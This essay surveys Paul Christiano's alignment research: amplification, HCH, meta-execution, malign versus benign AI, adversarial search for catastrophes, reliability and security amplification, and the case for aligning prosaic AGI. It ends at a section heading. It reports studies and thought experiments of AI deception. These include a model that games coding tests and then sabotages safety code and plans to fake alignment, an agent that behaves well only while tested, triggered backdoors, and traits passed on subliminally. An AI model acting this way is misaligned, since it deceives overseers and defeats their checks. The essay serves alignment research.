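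An obstruction can also be defined by a number. Let L(A) be the difficulty of the hardest concept that a policy A can work with. If amplification can't turn a policy below some threshold ℓ into one above it, the policies on either side of ℓ form an obstruction.

Christiano wanted research to produce both an amplification procedure that reaches many policies and an obstruction showing that no procedure can reach more. He thought a convincing obstruction would be useful in itself, because researchers could then ask whether "good behaviour" has a sensible definition for the policies in 𝓗. A reader found this circular, since dividing the policies already requires a definition of good behaviour. The objection seems fair for policies far beyond human ability, because people may have little idea which of those policies they would be happier with.

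### The limit of repeated amplification

Let H be the behaviour of a person together with every tool except A. An amplification procedure is then a fairly simple program F that calls H and A:

A⁺ = F(H, A)

Starting from the empty policy gives

∅⁺ = F(H, ∅)

∅⁺⁺ = F(H, ∅⁺) = F(H, F(H, ∅))

Since ∅ contributes nothing, each of these is a program that calls only H, and by induction this holds after any number of rounds. The programs are short, but the number of calls they make to H grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If F calls H once and the previous policy ten times, ten rounds take as many calls to H as there are people in the ten-level tree of HCH.

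Under what Christiano called simple ergodicity assumptions (roughly, that the starting policy matters less and less), the sequence converges to a policy Ω that another round doesn't change:

Ω = F(H, Ω)

Ω is very similar to HCH, the endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves. No computer could run Ω, but F and H together essentially determine it.

If amplification is monotonic, Ω is also an upper bound. Suppose Ω ⪰ B. Then Ω⁺ ⪰ B⁺, and since Ω⁺ is Ω, amplifying B can't produce anything better than Ω. A chain that starts from ∅ therefore never gets better than Ω. If Ω can't do a task, no number of rounds will produce a policy that can. Researchers can look for such tasks without any AI, by asking whether a large enough group of people could do them if each person worked for only a day.

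### Ways to amplify a policy

The simplest scheme in the post uses hints. For each observation, the program creates an agent that uses A and asks that agent for a hint that would help a copy of it respond. A second agent, the leader, sees the observation and the hint, then acts. Together they have twice as long to think as A alone.

In the next scheme, the leader can also create agents, copy them and ask them its own questions as often as it likes before acting. Christiano then let every agent, not just the leader, create further agents, and let messages contain pointers to them, as in ALBA.

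Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* illustrates this recursion with a multiplication problem. Ought, a nonprofit, wanted to build such systems from human workers, each with fifteen minutes. The first worker receives 351 × 5,019, sends parts of it to others, and adds up the results:

300 × 5,019 + 50 × 5,019 + 5,019 = 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019 = 1,761,669

The time limit is harder to apply to real workers. If the first worker's clock keeps running while the others calculate, the whole tree has only fifteen minutes, but if it stops, the first worker gets extra time to think. Ought preferred to stop the clock and give the partly finished page to a new worker after each answer, which loses anything the first worker knew but hadn't written down.

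Christiano's next scheme, universal amplification, adds a large external memory. The program stores each observation there and gives the leader its location. Agents can refer each other to stored data and run ordinary programs on it. Ought noted that recursion with pointers is already enough to compute anything a computer can, since each worker could carry out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. This guarantee is weak because somebody still has to know which steps to carry out.

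### Meta-execution

Christiano came to prefer a version called meta-execution, which combines the annotated functional programming of ALBA, the extended conversations of strong HCH, and an extra level of indirection. In *what does meta execution without indirection look like*, a puzzled reader guessed that without the indirection, the process would begin with the specific question somebody wants answered instead of the general question of what an agent should do next.

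Ought gave a similar explanation. In ordinary recursion, a worker who receives a customer's letter reads it and chooses the next step. In meta-execution, a second tree of workers makes that choice by answering the question "What action should we take in context #1?" The letter is hidden behind the pointer #1. A worker who follows the pointer finds pointers to the first word and to the remaining words, and following those eventually leads to single characters. One worker might ask what kind of letter it is and another whether it mentions a date, so no worker has to read the whole letter.

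According to Ought, a step that doesn't depend on the details of one letter can be reused for others. If reading the whole letter would make a worker malfunction, perhaps because the letter is manipulative, examining it in pieces may avoid the problem. The disadvantage is a lot of extra work on things a person could see at a glance.

The program also has to extract the answer piece by piece. It requests the first character of the reply, then the rest, and can reduce everything to yes-or-no questions. A budget of perhaps a billion operations keeps the process finite. Looking at an object or sending a message uses one operation. An agent that asks a question transfers part of its budget to the recipient, which can return whatever is left. An agent that runs out has to reply immediately, even if only to ask for more.

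A later reader worried that long conversations would defeat the purpose of dividing up the work. Once A is more capable than the person, the person's best strategy may be to give the whole task to one copy of A and keep telling it to continue. The scheme would then amount to one agent overseeing another with more time to think. The reader suggested telling the person not to do this, but saw that the restriction would sacrifice capability for safety.

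### A textbook that no single author understands

Christiano also described a task that seemed very hard to divide. Copies of H, a person who has never encountered calculus, each work for one day and must together write a very good textbook on general relativity. The most natural approach requires at least one copy to understand the theory, but perhaps nothing it could read or hear would teach it the theory in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread across many copies, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano thought this sounded hard, though his later guess about the ten-level tree was more hopeful.

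Some of the work is easy to divide among the copies. A copy can check a line of algebra against a written rule without knowing what the equation is for. Choosing an example that will clear up a student's confusion is harder to divide, because it seems to require understanding both the theory and the confusion. In principle, the copies could carry out a program that simulates someone studying physics for years, with each copy performing one step. But they wouldn't understand what the program was doing, so their good intentions would be little evidence that it was safe. Yudkowsky made a related objection in 2018.

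A defender of amplification proposed exploring such cases through a game in which a critic names a task that seems hard to divide and the defender suggests a division. The defender had played it and found it very hard to get stuck. The critic wanted to see a complete example first, or at least one path through it. This seems reasonable, because a defender who shows only the first division may have moved the difficulty into an unexamined subtask.

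Christiano suggested starting with real people, for example by combining many people who each think for an hour. He thought the most interesting obstruction to study was a concept slightly too complicated for any one of them to understand. Quickly evaluating experts' arguments might be easier to study and raises most of the same difficulties. He suspected that evaluating arguments only looked easier than solving problems from scratch, since a group that can evaluate arguments can much more easily construct them together.

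### A brain that encodes a random function

The textbook problem may have a solution, but Christiano also gave a case where he could prove that amplification gets stuck. Suppose Hugh's brain encodes a random function f. Anyone can give him a string of 0s and 1s, one digit per second, and he replies with 0 or 1. Each value of f is as unpredictable as a coin toss, and the only way to learn it is to ask him. Let N be the length of the amplification procedure in seconds. Let 𝓛 contain every policy in 𝒜 that people can implement using the values of f on strings of at most N digits. The proof has four steps:

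1. Amplify any policy A in 𝓛. By definition, every call to A needs f only on strings of at most N digits.
2. Hugh takes part for at most N seconds, so nobody can give him a longer string. A table of f for strings of at most N digits could replace him.
3. The same table is therefore enough to implement A⁺, and any policy that needs more than the table remains out of reach.
4. Because f is random, the table contains no information about its value on a string of N + 1 digits.

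If N is 2, the procedure can discover f(01) but not f(010). There are eight three-digit binary strings, and a policy that guesses all eight values has a 1 in 256 chance of getting them all right. Another round doesn't help, because Hugh again has only two seconds.

The proof shows only that amplification never gains access to the longer values. For 𝓛 to be an obstruction as Christiano defined it, policies that use those values must also be better, which depends on what f encodes. If f encodes meaningless bits, any other random bits would work just as well. If f encodes how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, a policy without that information may lose to a competitor that has it. Christiano considered this the worst case.

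The function might also encode Hugh's values. Even a very clever listener may need more than a day to find out what someone values, because the person may need a long time to reflect or scientists may have to study the brain. Christiano didn't think this obstruction was very important. As with act-based agents, he thought an agent with a minimal understanding of Hugh could avoid terrible outcomes, leave him in control and keep up with its competitors, and could learn the rest later.

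In the meantime, the agent would have only a rough idea of what Hugh considers terrible, so it would risk doing something terrible unless it was especially cautious. A reader thought this could be catastrophic, since computers think so fast that people's formal control might not matter. Caution would reduce the risk but could make the agent fall behind less cautious competitors.

### How hard Christiano thought the problem was

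Capability amplification looks easier than building a good AI directly. People start from a slightly weaker policy instead of from scratch, and they can spend a day improving on a policy that runs in a second. These advantages seemed large to Christiano, but he thought the problem might still contain the hardest aspects of alignment. If it did, alignment would have little to do with the algorithms needed to build an intelligent machine. He couldn't tell whether "good enough" solutions already existed or whether he had just restated the original problem.

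The first advantage, having a weak policy to start from, may be smaller than it looks. One commenter observed that a method for efficiently improving *any* weak policy could start with a randomly initialized neural network and solve the whole problem by repetition, so the weak policy can't make the problem much easier. Starting from a human helps more. The commenter thought the extra time and computation mattered most, and was fairly optimistic that a person who thought for long enough could surpass current human performance. Amplification also requires doing this through a particular structure.

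Christiano argued that MIRI's research faced a similar problem. In his view, MIRI had to break thinking down into steps that programmers could describe explicitly and run on transistors, while amplification needed only steps that a human could carry out. He concluded that a solution to MIRI's problem would also solve his. A critic doubted this, arguing that a method for letting an agent with well-defined values improve itself safely doesn't provide a way to divide up a task among short-lived people who don't know their own values. In a comment on *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, Christiano said he preferred a "surgical" approach, finding out exactly what researchers need to know about deliberation instead of seeking a general understanding of good reasoning.

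In the 2016 post, Christiano judged amplification less tractable than his other research problems and unlikely to be a good direction for machine-learning researchers. He thought it might suit philosophers, who could study how simple steps combine into good reasoning, as they do in a mathematical proof. A reader of the republished version was very surprised by this advice because the surrounding posts made amplification look like an excellent research direction. By then Christiano was himself working on it with machine-learning researchers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed amplification as a way to train systems on tasks too complicated for people to evaluate directly.

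## Benign and malign components and the worst case

Amplification answers one question with many calls to a weaker agent, so a single bad call can spoil the result. How much damage it does depends partly on whether the agent made a mistake or was working against the people it serves. Christiano named this difference in a short November 2016 post, "Benign AI", calling a system malign if it actively optimizes for something bad for the people it affects, and benign if it doesn't.

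A navigation program that sends a driver down a closed road because of an old map is benign. A program that has learned to keep itself in use, and hides its faults from the driver to do so, is malign even if its map is perfect.

Christiano set a low bar for "benign", accepting that a benign system might even blow up the world through incompetence. One reader argued that an AI wasn't benign if it let other AIs persuade its owner of false philosophical conclusions through messages. Christiano disagreed, comparing such an AI to a window, which is benign but doesn't protect people from seeing something that drives them mad.

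### Why a malign part is worse than a clumsy one

Suppose one part of an email system reads dates and gets 1 percent of them wrong, and a second part catches 95 percent of those errors. Only 0.05 percent of dates end up wrong. Now suppose the first part is malign, understands the second, and deliberately gets 1 percent of dates wrong. It can choose errors that the second part misses, so all of them get through, and it can save them for days when a missed appointment would do the most harm.

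Designers can measure a clumsy part's error rate and add enough checks to make it tolerable. This measurement is little use for a malign part, which may behave well as long as anyone is measuring it. The difference is one of degree, since a clumsy part that controls something dangerous can still cause a disaster.

By April 2018 Christiano was using "aligned" instead of "benign", for a system that is trying to do what its operator wants. A window is benign because it isn't hostile, but it isn't aligned because it isn't trying to do anything. An assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is both benign and aligned if the assistant believed the person wanted apples. An aligned AI might build an unaligned one while trying to build another like itself.

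Shah liked this way of dividing the problem because a system that is trying to help seems much less likely to cause human extinction through its mistakes. Another reader objected that it moved urgent problems, such as protecting people's values from manipulation by other AIs, out of "alignment" and into "competence". Christiano conceded that he shouldn't have used a definition to suggest which problems were less urgent. He also called his definition extremely imprecise. "Trying" can't simply mean pursuing whatever the training process rewarded, since evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness and people don't go through life trying to maximize it.

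### How good ratings can produce a malign agent

The example of evolution suggests one way training could go wrong even if every rating were correct. Suppose Arthur's training could produce either of two neural networks. One sorts Hugh's mail well because it has learned to care about that. The other has some unrelated aim, and sorts the mail well because it has worked out that training will otherwise change it. Both earn the same reward in every rated episode, so the ratings give no reason to prefer the first. They behave differently only when the second sees a chance to pursue its own aim safely.

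A malign agent needn't be that calculating. A network might have a harmful behavior that only a very unusual message triggers. If no such message comes up in training, the ratings won't correct that behavior.

Late in 2016 Christiano gave a stranger argument, about a predictor with unlimited computing power. The predictor uses the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which includes every possible computer program as an explanation of the data. A program of L bits gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs count for more. The predictor discards programs that have made wrong predictions and combines the rest according to their weights. This is often treated as an ideal of good prediction.

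Some short programs simulate entire universes, and intelligent life may evolve in a few of them. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates the argument that the inhabitants may realize somebody could be using their universe's output as a prediction, and that they have an incentive to alter that output to get what they want. They would predict accurately until an important decision depended on their predictions, and then give whatever answer served their purposes.

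The inhabitants may also have an advantage over the honest explanation. Suppose the honest program takes 600 bits, 200 of which specify which data stream in our universe to predict, and the inhabitants' universe takes 400 bits. The inhabitants can imitate only the streams that somebody uses for important decisions. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ such streams and the inhabitants divide their effort equally among them, the effective length of their explanation is 400 + 100 = 500 bits. The predictor then gives their explanation 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight as the honest program.

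One objection is that nobody can compute the universal prior. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that the simulated reasoners couldn't use or simulate it either, so it is unclear what it would mean for them to search for universes that use it. Xu's version of the argument refers to universes using "a version of" the prior, which might include approximations that somebody could run.

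Another objection is that the predictor may be right. If its evidence supports the conclusion that it is in a simulation whose owners will interfere, people should accept that conclusion too, and no attack has occurred. Cole Wyeth held this view before *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), in which Wyeth reported moving somewhat toward Christiano's view.

None of this is much evidence about neural networks, which are far too small to contain universes. But the argument does describe a predictor that could match all its data and still be malign, even if nothing was wrong with the data.

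### What happened when models learned to cheat

Anthropic produced more practical evidence in 2025. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the test program early with a success signal. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks they knew were vulnerable to such cheating.

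The model learned to cheat, as the team expected. At about the same point, it began to behave badly in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the team asked it to work on code for AI safety research, including a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of cases. When they asked about its goals, about half the time its private reasoning showed an intention to fake good behaviour.

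After standard safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved as an agent. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. The model still cheated in nearly every case, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. This suggests that what the model learned depended on whether cheating counted as breaking the rules.

In the experiment, a narrow fault in the ratings led to hostile behaviour elsewhere, which makes it harder to draw a sharp line between faulty ratings and malign motives. The experiment doesn't show that good ratings can produce a malign agent, because the ratings were wrong whenever the model cheated successfully. The researchers had also made cheating easy to discover.

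### Searching for catastrophes before they happen

One remedy for an agent that misbehaves only on rare inputs is to search for those inputs deliberately. Christiano described the problem in *Learning with catastrophes*, posted on 28 May 2016. A catastrophe is an event so bad that the agent's designers won't accept it even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles an hour on a residential street and hitting a pedestrian.

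An agent goes through a series of episodes, each producing a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. During training, an oracle can label any transcript, including an invented one, as catastrophic or not. A transcript is catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible enough that it should have been able to handle them. In real use there is no time to consult the oracle, and one catastrophe counts as total failure. The goal is to earn about as much reward as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

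With unlimited computation, this is easy:

1. Before each real episode, run the agent in every possible environment.
2. If any transcript is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, go ahead with the episode.

Christiano argued that a competent learner will eventually stop causing catastrophes. But it is hard to find the situations that trigger them, because even an environment consisting of fifty yes-or-no observations would have 2⁵⁰, or about a thousand trillion, possible combinations to try.

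He therefore proposed replacing the search with an opponent, an idea he developed in a post on red teams, which are groups that attack their own side's system to find weaknesses. Agent A plays against an adversary B, which controls what A observes and wins if the transcript is catastrophic. Whenever B wins, A trains on the transcript with a reward of −1 and B with a reward of +1. Whenever B loses, B gets −1. A moves on to a real episode only after B has failed N times in a row.

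An adversary that is rewarded for causing a rare mistake can search for it directly. This is a large improvement on ALBA's random ratings, which would hardly ever catch such a mistake.

But B can find only situations it can construct. Suppose A misbehaves when it sees a message with a valid digital signature from Hugh's bank, because the signature proves it is no longer in a test. B can't forge the signature, so A passes every test but misbehaves when the bank sends Hugh a real statement. Christiano thought the method had serious problems and couldn't work on its own, though it might work in combination with others. In February 2017 he listed it as an approach to reliability, along with agreement among several models and learning the right model in the first place. He later dropped agreement from the list and added interpretability (examining how a network works inside) and formal verification.

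The oracle can misjudge a powerful agent just as any overseer can, so Christiano wanted a team of people and AI systems that was together more competent than the agent, along with a solution to informed oversight. Shah noticed another strong assumption, that some policy avoids catastrophe *whatever* the environment does. The assumption fails if the oracle judges only by outcomes, because an environment can produce a catastrophe regardless of the agent's actions. The oracle would have to judge whether the agent knowingly caused harm, which would make the task closer to training an agent never to work against people. Shah also thought that even a fairly weak agent that cooperated with correction would know enough to avoid most catastrophes.

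### How one bad call in a billion becomes one in ten

Amplification makes rare failures more common. Suppose each call to an agent is malign with probability ε, an amplified system makes k independent calls, and one malign call is enough to corrupt its answer. The amplified system then fails with probability

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ ≈ kε.

With ten calls that each fail 1 percent of the time, this comes to 9.6 percent. If the next agent learns to imitate the amplified system, it starts with a failure rate of about kε, and another round multiplies that by k again. After n levels the rate is about kⁿε for as long as that number stays small. With k = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁹:

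| Levels of amplification | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 | 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | about 1 in 10 |
| 5 | almost certain |

Starting with a much better agent buys surprisingly little. Making the first agent 100 times more reliable allows exactly one more level.

The assumption that one malign call ruins everything is pessimistic, because the person or agent that receives a bad answer may reject it. This assumption is more reasonable for malign calls than for honest errors, because a malign agent would choose an answer that the recipient is likely to accept.

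Training on ratings also tolerates the overseer's occasional errors better than imitation does. Suppose a good action deserves 0.9 and a terrible one 0.1, but 1 percent of the time the overseer fails and gives the good action 0 and the terrible one 1. Their expected ratings are 0.891 and 0.109, so an agent that maximizes expected rating still chooses the good action. Christiano noted this advantage, but warned that a learner that doesn't maximize its reward perfectly will still fail at some rate, which amplification then multiplies.

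### Reliability amplification

On 20 October 2016 Christiano proposed a step to push the failure rate back down. Engineers who need a dependable answer from undependable computers often run the calculation three times and take the majority. If each run fails independently with probability ε, the majority is wrong when exactly two runs fail or all three do:

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³

Voting reduces a failure rate of 1 percent to about 0.03 percent. Combined with amplification at k = 100, one full round changes the failure rate from ε to roughly 3 × (100ε)², or 30,000ε², so the rate falls only if ε starts below about 1 in 30,000. An agent that starts at one failure in a billion becomes more reliable with every round, while one that starts at 1 in 10,000 goes to about 3 in 10,000 and keeps getting worse.

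Agents that write plans or letters rarely produce identical answers, so a program can't just count matching ones. In Christiano's version, three agents talk for a while and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the program picks at random from those with the most votes. If one agent is malign, the other two have to recognize each other's proposals as good more often than chance.

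He stated several limits:

- If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and agents with different good answers can't agree at all, voting never gets the failure rate below 1 percent.
- Long tasks need a shared plan. Once the group acts on one agent's private idea, the others may be unable to continue if that agent fails.
- The agents must be about equally able. A malign agent much cleverer than the other two could tip the vote toward whichever of their proposals contains a flaw they can't see.
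- Time that agents spend arguing is time they don't spend on the task, so reliability costs some capability.

Christiano expected a real scheme to reduce failures by a constant factor instead of squaring them. Let a reliability step divide the failure rate by R at a cost of Δ in capability, and let a capability step gain Δ′ but multiply the failure rate by R′. The two together make progress if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

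For example, if R′ is 100 and R is 10, each capability step needs two reliability steps to undo its damage, so it has to gain more capability than those two steps lose together. Christiano thought the condition quite plausible but "definitely not a sure thing". He added the voting scheme to his ALBA code, which moved one issue from the list of things that would fail to the list of things that needed improvement.

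The assumption of independence seems the weakest part. The formula treats each agent as an independent draw from a pool containing a few malign ones. One reader doubted that three identical agents could usefully check each other, and another asked where a failure that doesn't depend on the input would come from. Separate training runs might occasionally produce a malign agent by chance, but three voters would then need three training runs. Three copies from a single run share all its faults. If every copy fails on the same one input in a million, voting can't reduce the failure rate on random inputs below one in a million, and an adversary who knows that input can send it every time.

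### Faults that pass from teacher to student

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found one way related models can share faults that are hard to see. In *Subliminal Learning*, they gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it produce sequences of numbers. They kept only the plain lists of numbers and trained a "student" on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before training and more than 60 percent of the time afterward.

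Harmful traits passed on in the same way. The researchers trained one teacher to write insecure code, which also made it hostile in ordinary conversation. They then removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to neutral questions almost 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for students of a normal teacher.

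The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. This matters for Christiano's plan because he suggested saving computation by starting each new agent from the previous agent's state. An overseer could then check every training example, find nothing wrong, and still pass on a malign trait. The result applies most directly to students that imitate their teachers' output. It is less clear that a trait would pass through ratings alone, which carry much less information.

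### Security amplification

Voting can't fix an input on which every copy fails, so Christiano treated such inputs as a separate problem in a post of 26 October 2016. He later explained the problem in *Universality and security amplification* using an example about copies of himself. If a clever argument persuaded one copy to sabotage a group project, showing the same argument to ten copies would persuade all ten.

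He measured a policy's security by how hard it is to find an input on which it behaves badly. Security amplification is the problem of using a policy to build another that is much harder to attack. The difficulty has to multiply with each round of amplification. If the first agent takes an hour to break, ten rounds of doubling raise that to 1,024 hours, while ten rounds that each add an hour raise it to only eleven.

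Christiano's candidate was meta-execution, because it already keeps any one agent from reading a whole message. Suppose an agent fails whenever it sees or even thinks of a certain phrase. The agents could work with descriptions of what the words mean and choose their own wording partly at random. An attacker would then have to get the agents to produce the phrase themselves instead of just sending it.

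A persuasive but bad argument is harder to deal with, since somebody eventually has to judge it. The agents could check each step separately and then ask whether that sequence of steps ought to have convinced them. But an argument might pass this test, a test of the test, and so on without end. Such an argument would be an obstruction, because no number of rounds would make it harder to find. Christiano couldn't think of a plausible example, and wasn't sure that "bad" would be the right word for one.

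Even if it works, the method removes only weaknesses that came from the human. It leaves those that training introduces, and it doesn't protect an overseer from the agent it is currently training. That protection still has to come from informed oversight. The human also has to be fairly secure from the start. Christiano expected it to be hard to tell whether a round had improved security, though he had tried meta-execution in a programming project and came away more optimistic. In a note added later, he still found the general approach plausible but wrote that meta-execution "on its own can't work". A later reader compared the approach to building a bureaucracy, which might behave badly even if each of its officials behaves well.

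## Prosaic AI and the demand that safe systems compete

Christiano's work on reliability and oversight assumed that powerful AI would come from machine learning. He defended that assumption in a post of 19 November 2016, arguing that researchers might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what people can do, just by scaling up known techniques. He called such a system "prosaic AGI" because it would involve no fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He also argued that nobody would know how to align it, and that waiting for it to arrive wouldn't help much.

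In 2016, programmers could write code that might conceivably learn superhuman skills by reinforcement learning, given enough computing power and tuning, but they couldn't write comparable code to make the resulting system pursue its owners' interests. The existing ideas for doing so were research projects, and researchers would need more good ideas just to decide which experiments to run.

### What waiting would teach

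Some researchers preferred to deal with the problem of aligning AGI when it arose. Christiano replied that if prosaic AGI was plausible, they might already know what that problem would look like. Building the system would show which approach worked, fill in many details and make experiments possible. He expected this to make alignment researchers several times more efficient, but not to take them from having no idea how to proceed to understanding the problem. Prosaic AGI, by definition, arrives without the kind of discovery that might give them that understanding.

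He also put a limit on how much the missing details could matter. Suppose the right alignment method depends entirely on which of several designs turns out to work, and the likeliest design has probability p. Researchers can bet on that design now, so

speedup from knowing the design in advance ≤ 1/p

If p is one quarter, knowing the answer makes them at most four times as productive. This limit is reassuring only if there are few designs to choose from. Christiano thought there were few, because the details most likely to matter were large-scale architectural choices.

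His example of what could go wrong was much like the autonomous corporations in his 2014 document on the steering problem. A "decentralized autonomous organization" would use powerful reinforcement learning to maximize profit, and might extort or manipulate its rivals. While such firms were weak, shareholders could collect the profits as long as they controlled the computers and the reward signal, and ordinary laws could keep the firms useful to everyone else. Neither safeguard would be dependable once the firms were much more powerful than their owners and the police. Nobody knew how to replace profit with a reward that captured what people wanted.

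A later reader objected that a trained agent doesn't necessarily pursue reward. The reader argued that rewards change how the agent thinks, so well-chosen ones might produce an agent that cares about human wishes. Christiano agreed that an agent can earn a high reward without trying to, but he didn't think anyone knew how to choose rewards that would have the desired effect.

### How likely and how urgent

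Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10 percent. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and over the previous thirty years learning algorithms with enough computation and data had done surprisingly well compared with methods that required programmers to understand thinking. If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a significant chance of roughly human-level systems within ten to twenty years.

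He also guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within fifteen years as it was if AI came later, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then. This was only a rule of thumb about diminishing returns, but it has a large effect on priorities. If the chance of early arrival is 20 percent, for example, the two cases contribute

early: 0.2 × 10 = 2

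late: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

The early case then accounts for about 71 percent of the work's expected value, although it is only a quarter as likely. Christiano also thought early AGI was much more likely to be prosaic.

Even if AGI needed a new idea, he expected it to use many of the same techniques, so part of the work would carry over. The work would be wasted if alignment proved very easy, but in that case researchers should be able to find a solution quickly and move on. He concluded that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

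### MIRI's doubts and Christiano's reply

MIRI's researchers thought this was probably the wrong kind of system to align. Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein believed that messy-looking problems often have a simple, undiscovered principle behind them. Minimax, the rule by which a chess program chooses the move that leaves it best off after the opponent's best reply, is a cleaned-up version of what a careful player does. Somebody who understands the rule can explain why the program made a move. The researchers wanted a similar account of intelligence in general, and they distrusted any claim that a system was aligned if nobody could give one. Programmers who train a network to handle a confusing part of reasoning still don't understand that part, even though the network now carries it out.

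Christiano suspected that good reasoning might be as hard to reduce to simple rules as biology is. He also thought it unreasonable to be confident that nobody could align prosaic AGI. Such a claim covers every method anyone might invent, like the claim that nobody can break into a certain computer. The arguments he had seen were not nearly rigorous enough to justify that confidence.

He wanted to find out if the pessimists were right, because in that case people would be unable to catch up on alignment after building AGI, and preventing a catastrophe would depend on coordination. Strong evidence that they were right might persuade AI researchers to change course. This seems a good reason to study the problem even for someone who expects to fail, provided that the failure produces an explanation other people can check, which years of unsuccessful attempts might not do.

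The disagreement had narrowed only a little by August 2019. In *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview by the research project AI Impacts, Christiano guessed that MIRI considered aligning prosaic AI "probably impossible". He gave at least a one in three chance that researchers would solve the problem on paper in advance, with no extra engineering, and thought MIRI's figure was close to zero. As he understood it, part of MIRI's case was that doing a thing right takes more steps than just doing it, and that large organizations in a hurry tend to skip steps.

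Christiano's optimism came largely from his experience with algorithms. He thought most clearly stated problems were either provably impossible or solvable with some years of effort, so a few failed attempts were weak evidence that a problem was very hard. This reasoning may not apply to alignment, which nobody has stated as clearly as a typical problem in computer science. He acknowledged that messier problems are more likely to need a lot of work.

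He also told AI Impacts what would change his mind, such as an AI that behaved well to gain people's trust while planning to betray them later, despite modest efforts to prevent this. The model that learned to cheat in Anthropic's 2025 experiment came fairly close, but the researchers had deliberately made cheating easy, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what happens when developers try to prevent such behaviour.

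### Why a safe system has to compete

Anyone can avoid building a dangerous AI by building less capable software, such as a spreadsheet. Christiano therefore judged a method by how much capability its users would have to give up. In an earlier post, he described his goal as minimizing the gap between how well AI systems can serve human values and how well they can pursue other values.

If everyone agreed to use only systems with limited abilities that people can control, anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage, and some people may even prefer a world that AI dominates. If the advantage were large, a few defectors could overtake the rest. Christiano compared the situation to nuclear weapons and thought society would probably cope, though with a significant risk of disaster.

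A simple model shows how much the size of the advantage matters. Careless developers start with 1 percent of all resources and double them every year, and careful developers multiply theirs by g. The careless group controls half of everything after

t = ln 99 / ln(2/g) years.

If safety slows the careful group's growth from 100 to 50 percent a year, so that g is 1.5, this takes about 16 years. If growth falls only to 90 percent, it takes about 90 years. A method that slows growth less still leaves an incentive to defect, but it gives people much longer to negotiate and enforce an agreement. In his January 2017 slides, Christiano similarly warned of an incentive to "skimp" on alignment. He wrote that if researchers can't make aligned AI competitive, society faces a legal and political problem whose difficulty depends on how close they came.

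In 2018 he said that competitive pressure was in some sense the only reason there was a problem. But he guessed that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without competition, because people would still want to be richer next year.

His precise standard was that the extra cost of alignment should grow sublinearly with the cost of the unaligned system. If the unaligned system costs C and aligning it costs an extra f(C), then f(C)/C should approach zero as C grows. For example, if f(C) = √C, a system that costs 100 units needs 10 more for alignment, or 10 percent, while a system that costs 10,000 needs 100 more, or 1 percent.

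One reader doubted that an AI could be made to serve complex human values so easily, because an AI that has to consult a person, or carry a complicated description of what people want, is harder to design, maintain and protect than one with a simple goal. Christiano replied that he hoped for a small amount of extra work, not none. For each research program that might lead to powerful AI, he wanted a way to build a benign system that was nearly as good from the same ingredients, such as hardware and optimization algorithms.

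The reader pointed out that a recipe for technique A and another for technique B might both fail when somebody combined the two. Christiano planned to deal with A, then B, then the combination, starting with the techniques developers seemed likely to use. He expected to find no recipe for some techniques, possibly including software that learns to predict how people would rate a translation and then searches for the translation with the highest predicted rating. He thought that if researchers could show that such a technique had no competitive aligned version, they could persuade others to treat it with care.

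### Secure and scalable as well

On 6 February 2017 Christiano listed competitiveness alongside two other requirements. A *secure* method has to work even in the least convenient world, as if an adversary had chosen the conditions to make it fail. He didn't expect AI systems to perform well in every situation, but hoped they would never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, at least while people controlled the hardware and the training process. Experiments alone can't establish this, so a secure method also needs an argument for why it works. He worried less about human attackers than about a future in which launching an attack takes only money and the proceeds can fund more attacks.

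A *scalable* method keeps working as the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. Reward functions that programmers write by hand probably don't scale, because a capable enough learner will find where they differ from what the programmers wanted. Without a scalable method, researchers would have to keep repairing their safeguards as AI improved, possibly while AI itself was speeding up the improvement. MIRI's researchers partly agreed. In their 2016 agenda on machine learning, Taylor and colleagues cited Christiano's argument and rejected long-term reliance on methods that work only if a system doesn't discover some fact or think of some strategy.

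Together these requirements eliminate most research programs, as Christiano intended. He thought that when the future is uncertain, people easily decide that a mediocre method will probably be good enough. It is also easier to see that a method has a serious disadvantage than to estimate how large the disadvantage will be. For example, a method that forbids developers to use a certain technique clearly isn't competitive in general, but the size of the loss depends on how important that technique becomes.

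A reader of the republished post worried that the requirements might be impossible to meet, and that researchers might be unable to prove this. The reader feared they could spend years trying to make a system provably reliable while ordinary systems turned out to be reliable enough in practice. Christiano replied that he saw no fundamental obstacle yet, and that understanding one would help people prepare for a world without a fully satisfactory solution. The objection is hard to dismiss, because this reply works only if researchers can recognize an obstacle when they meet one. The reader tentatively doubted that thought alone would produce such clear results.

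### The scheme of March 2017

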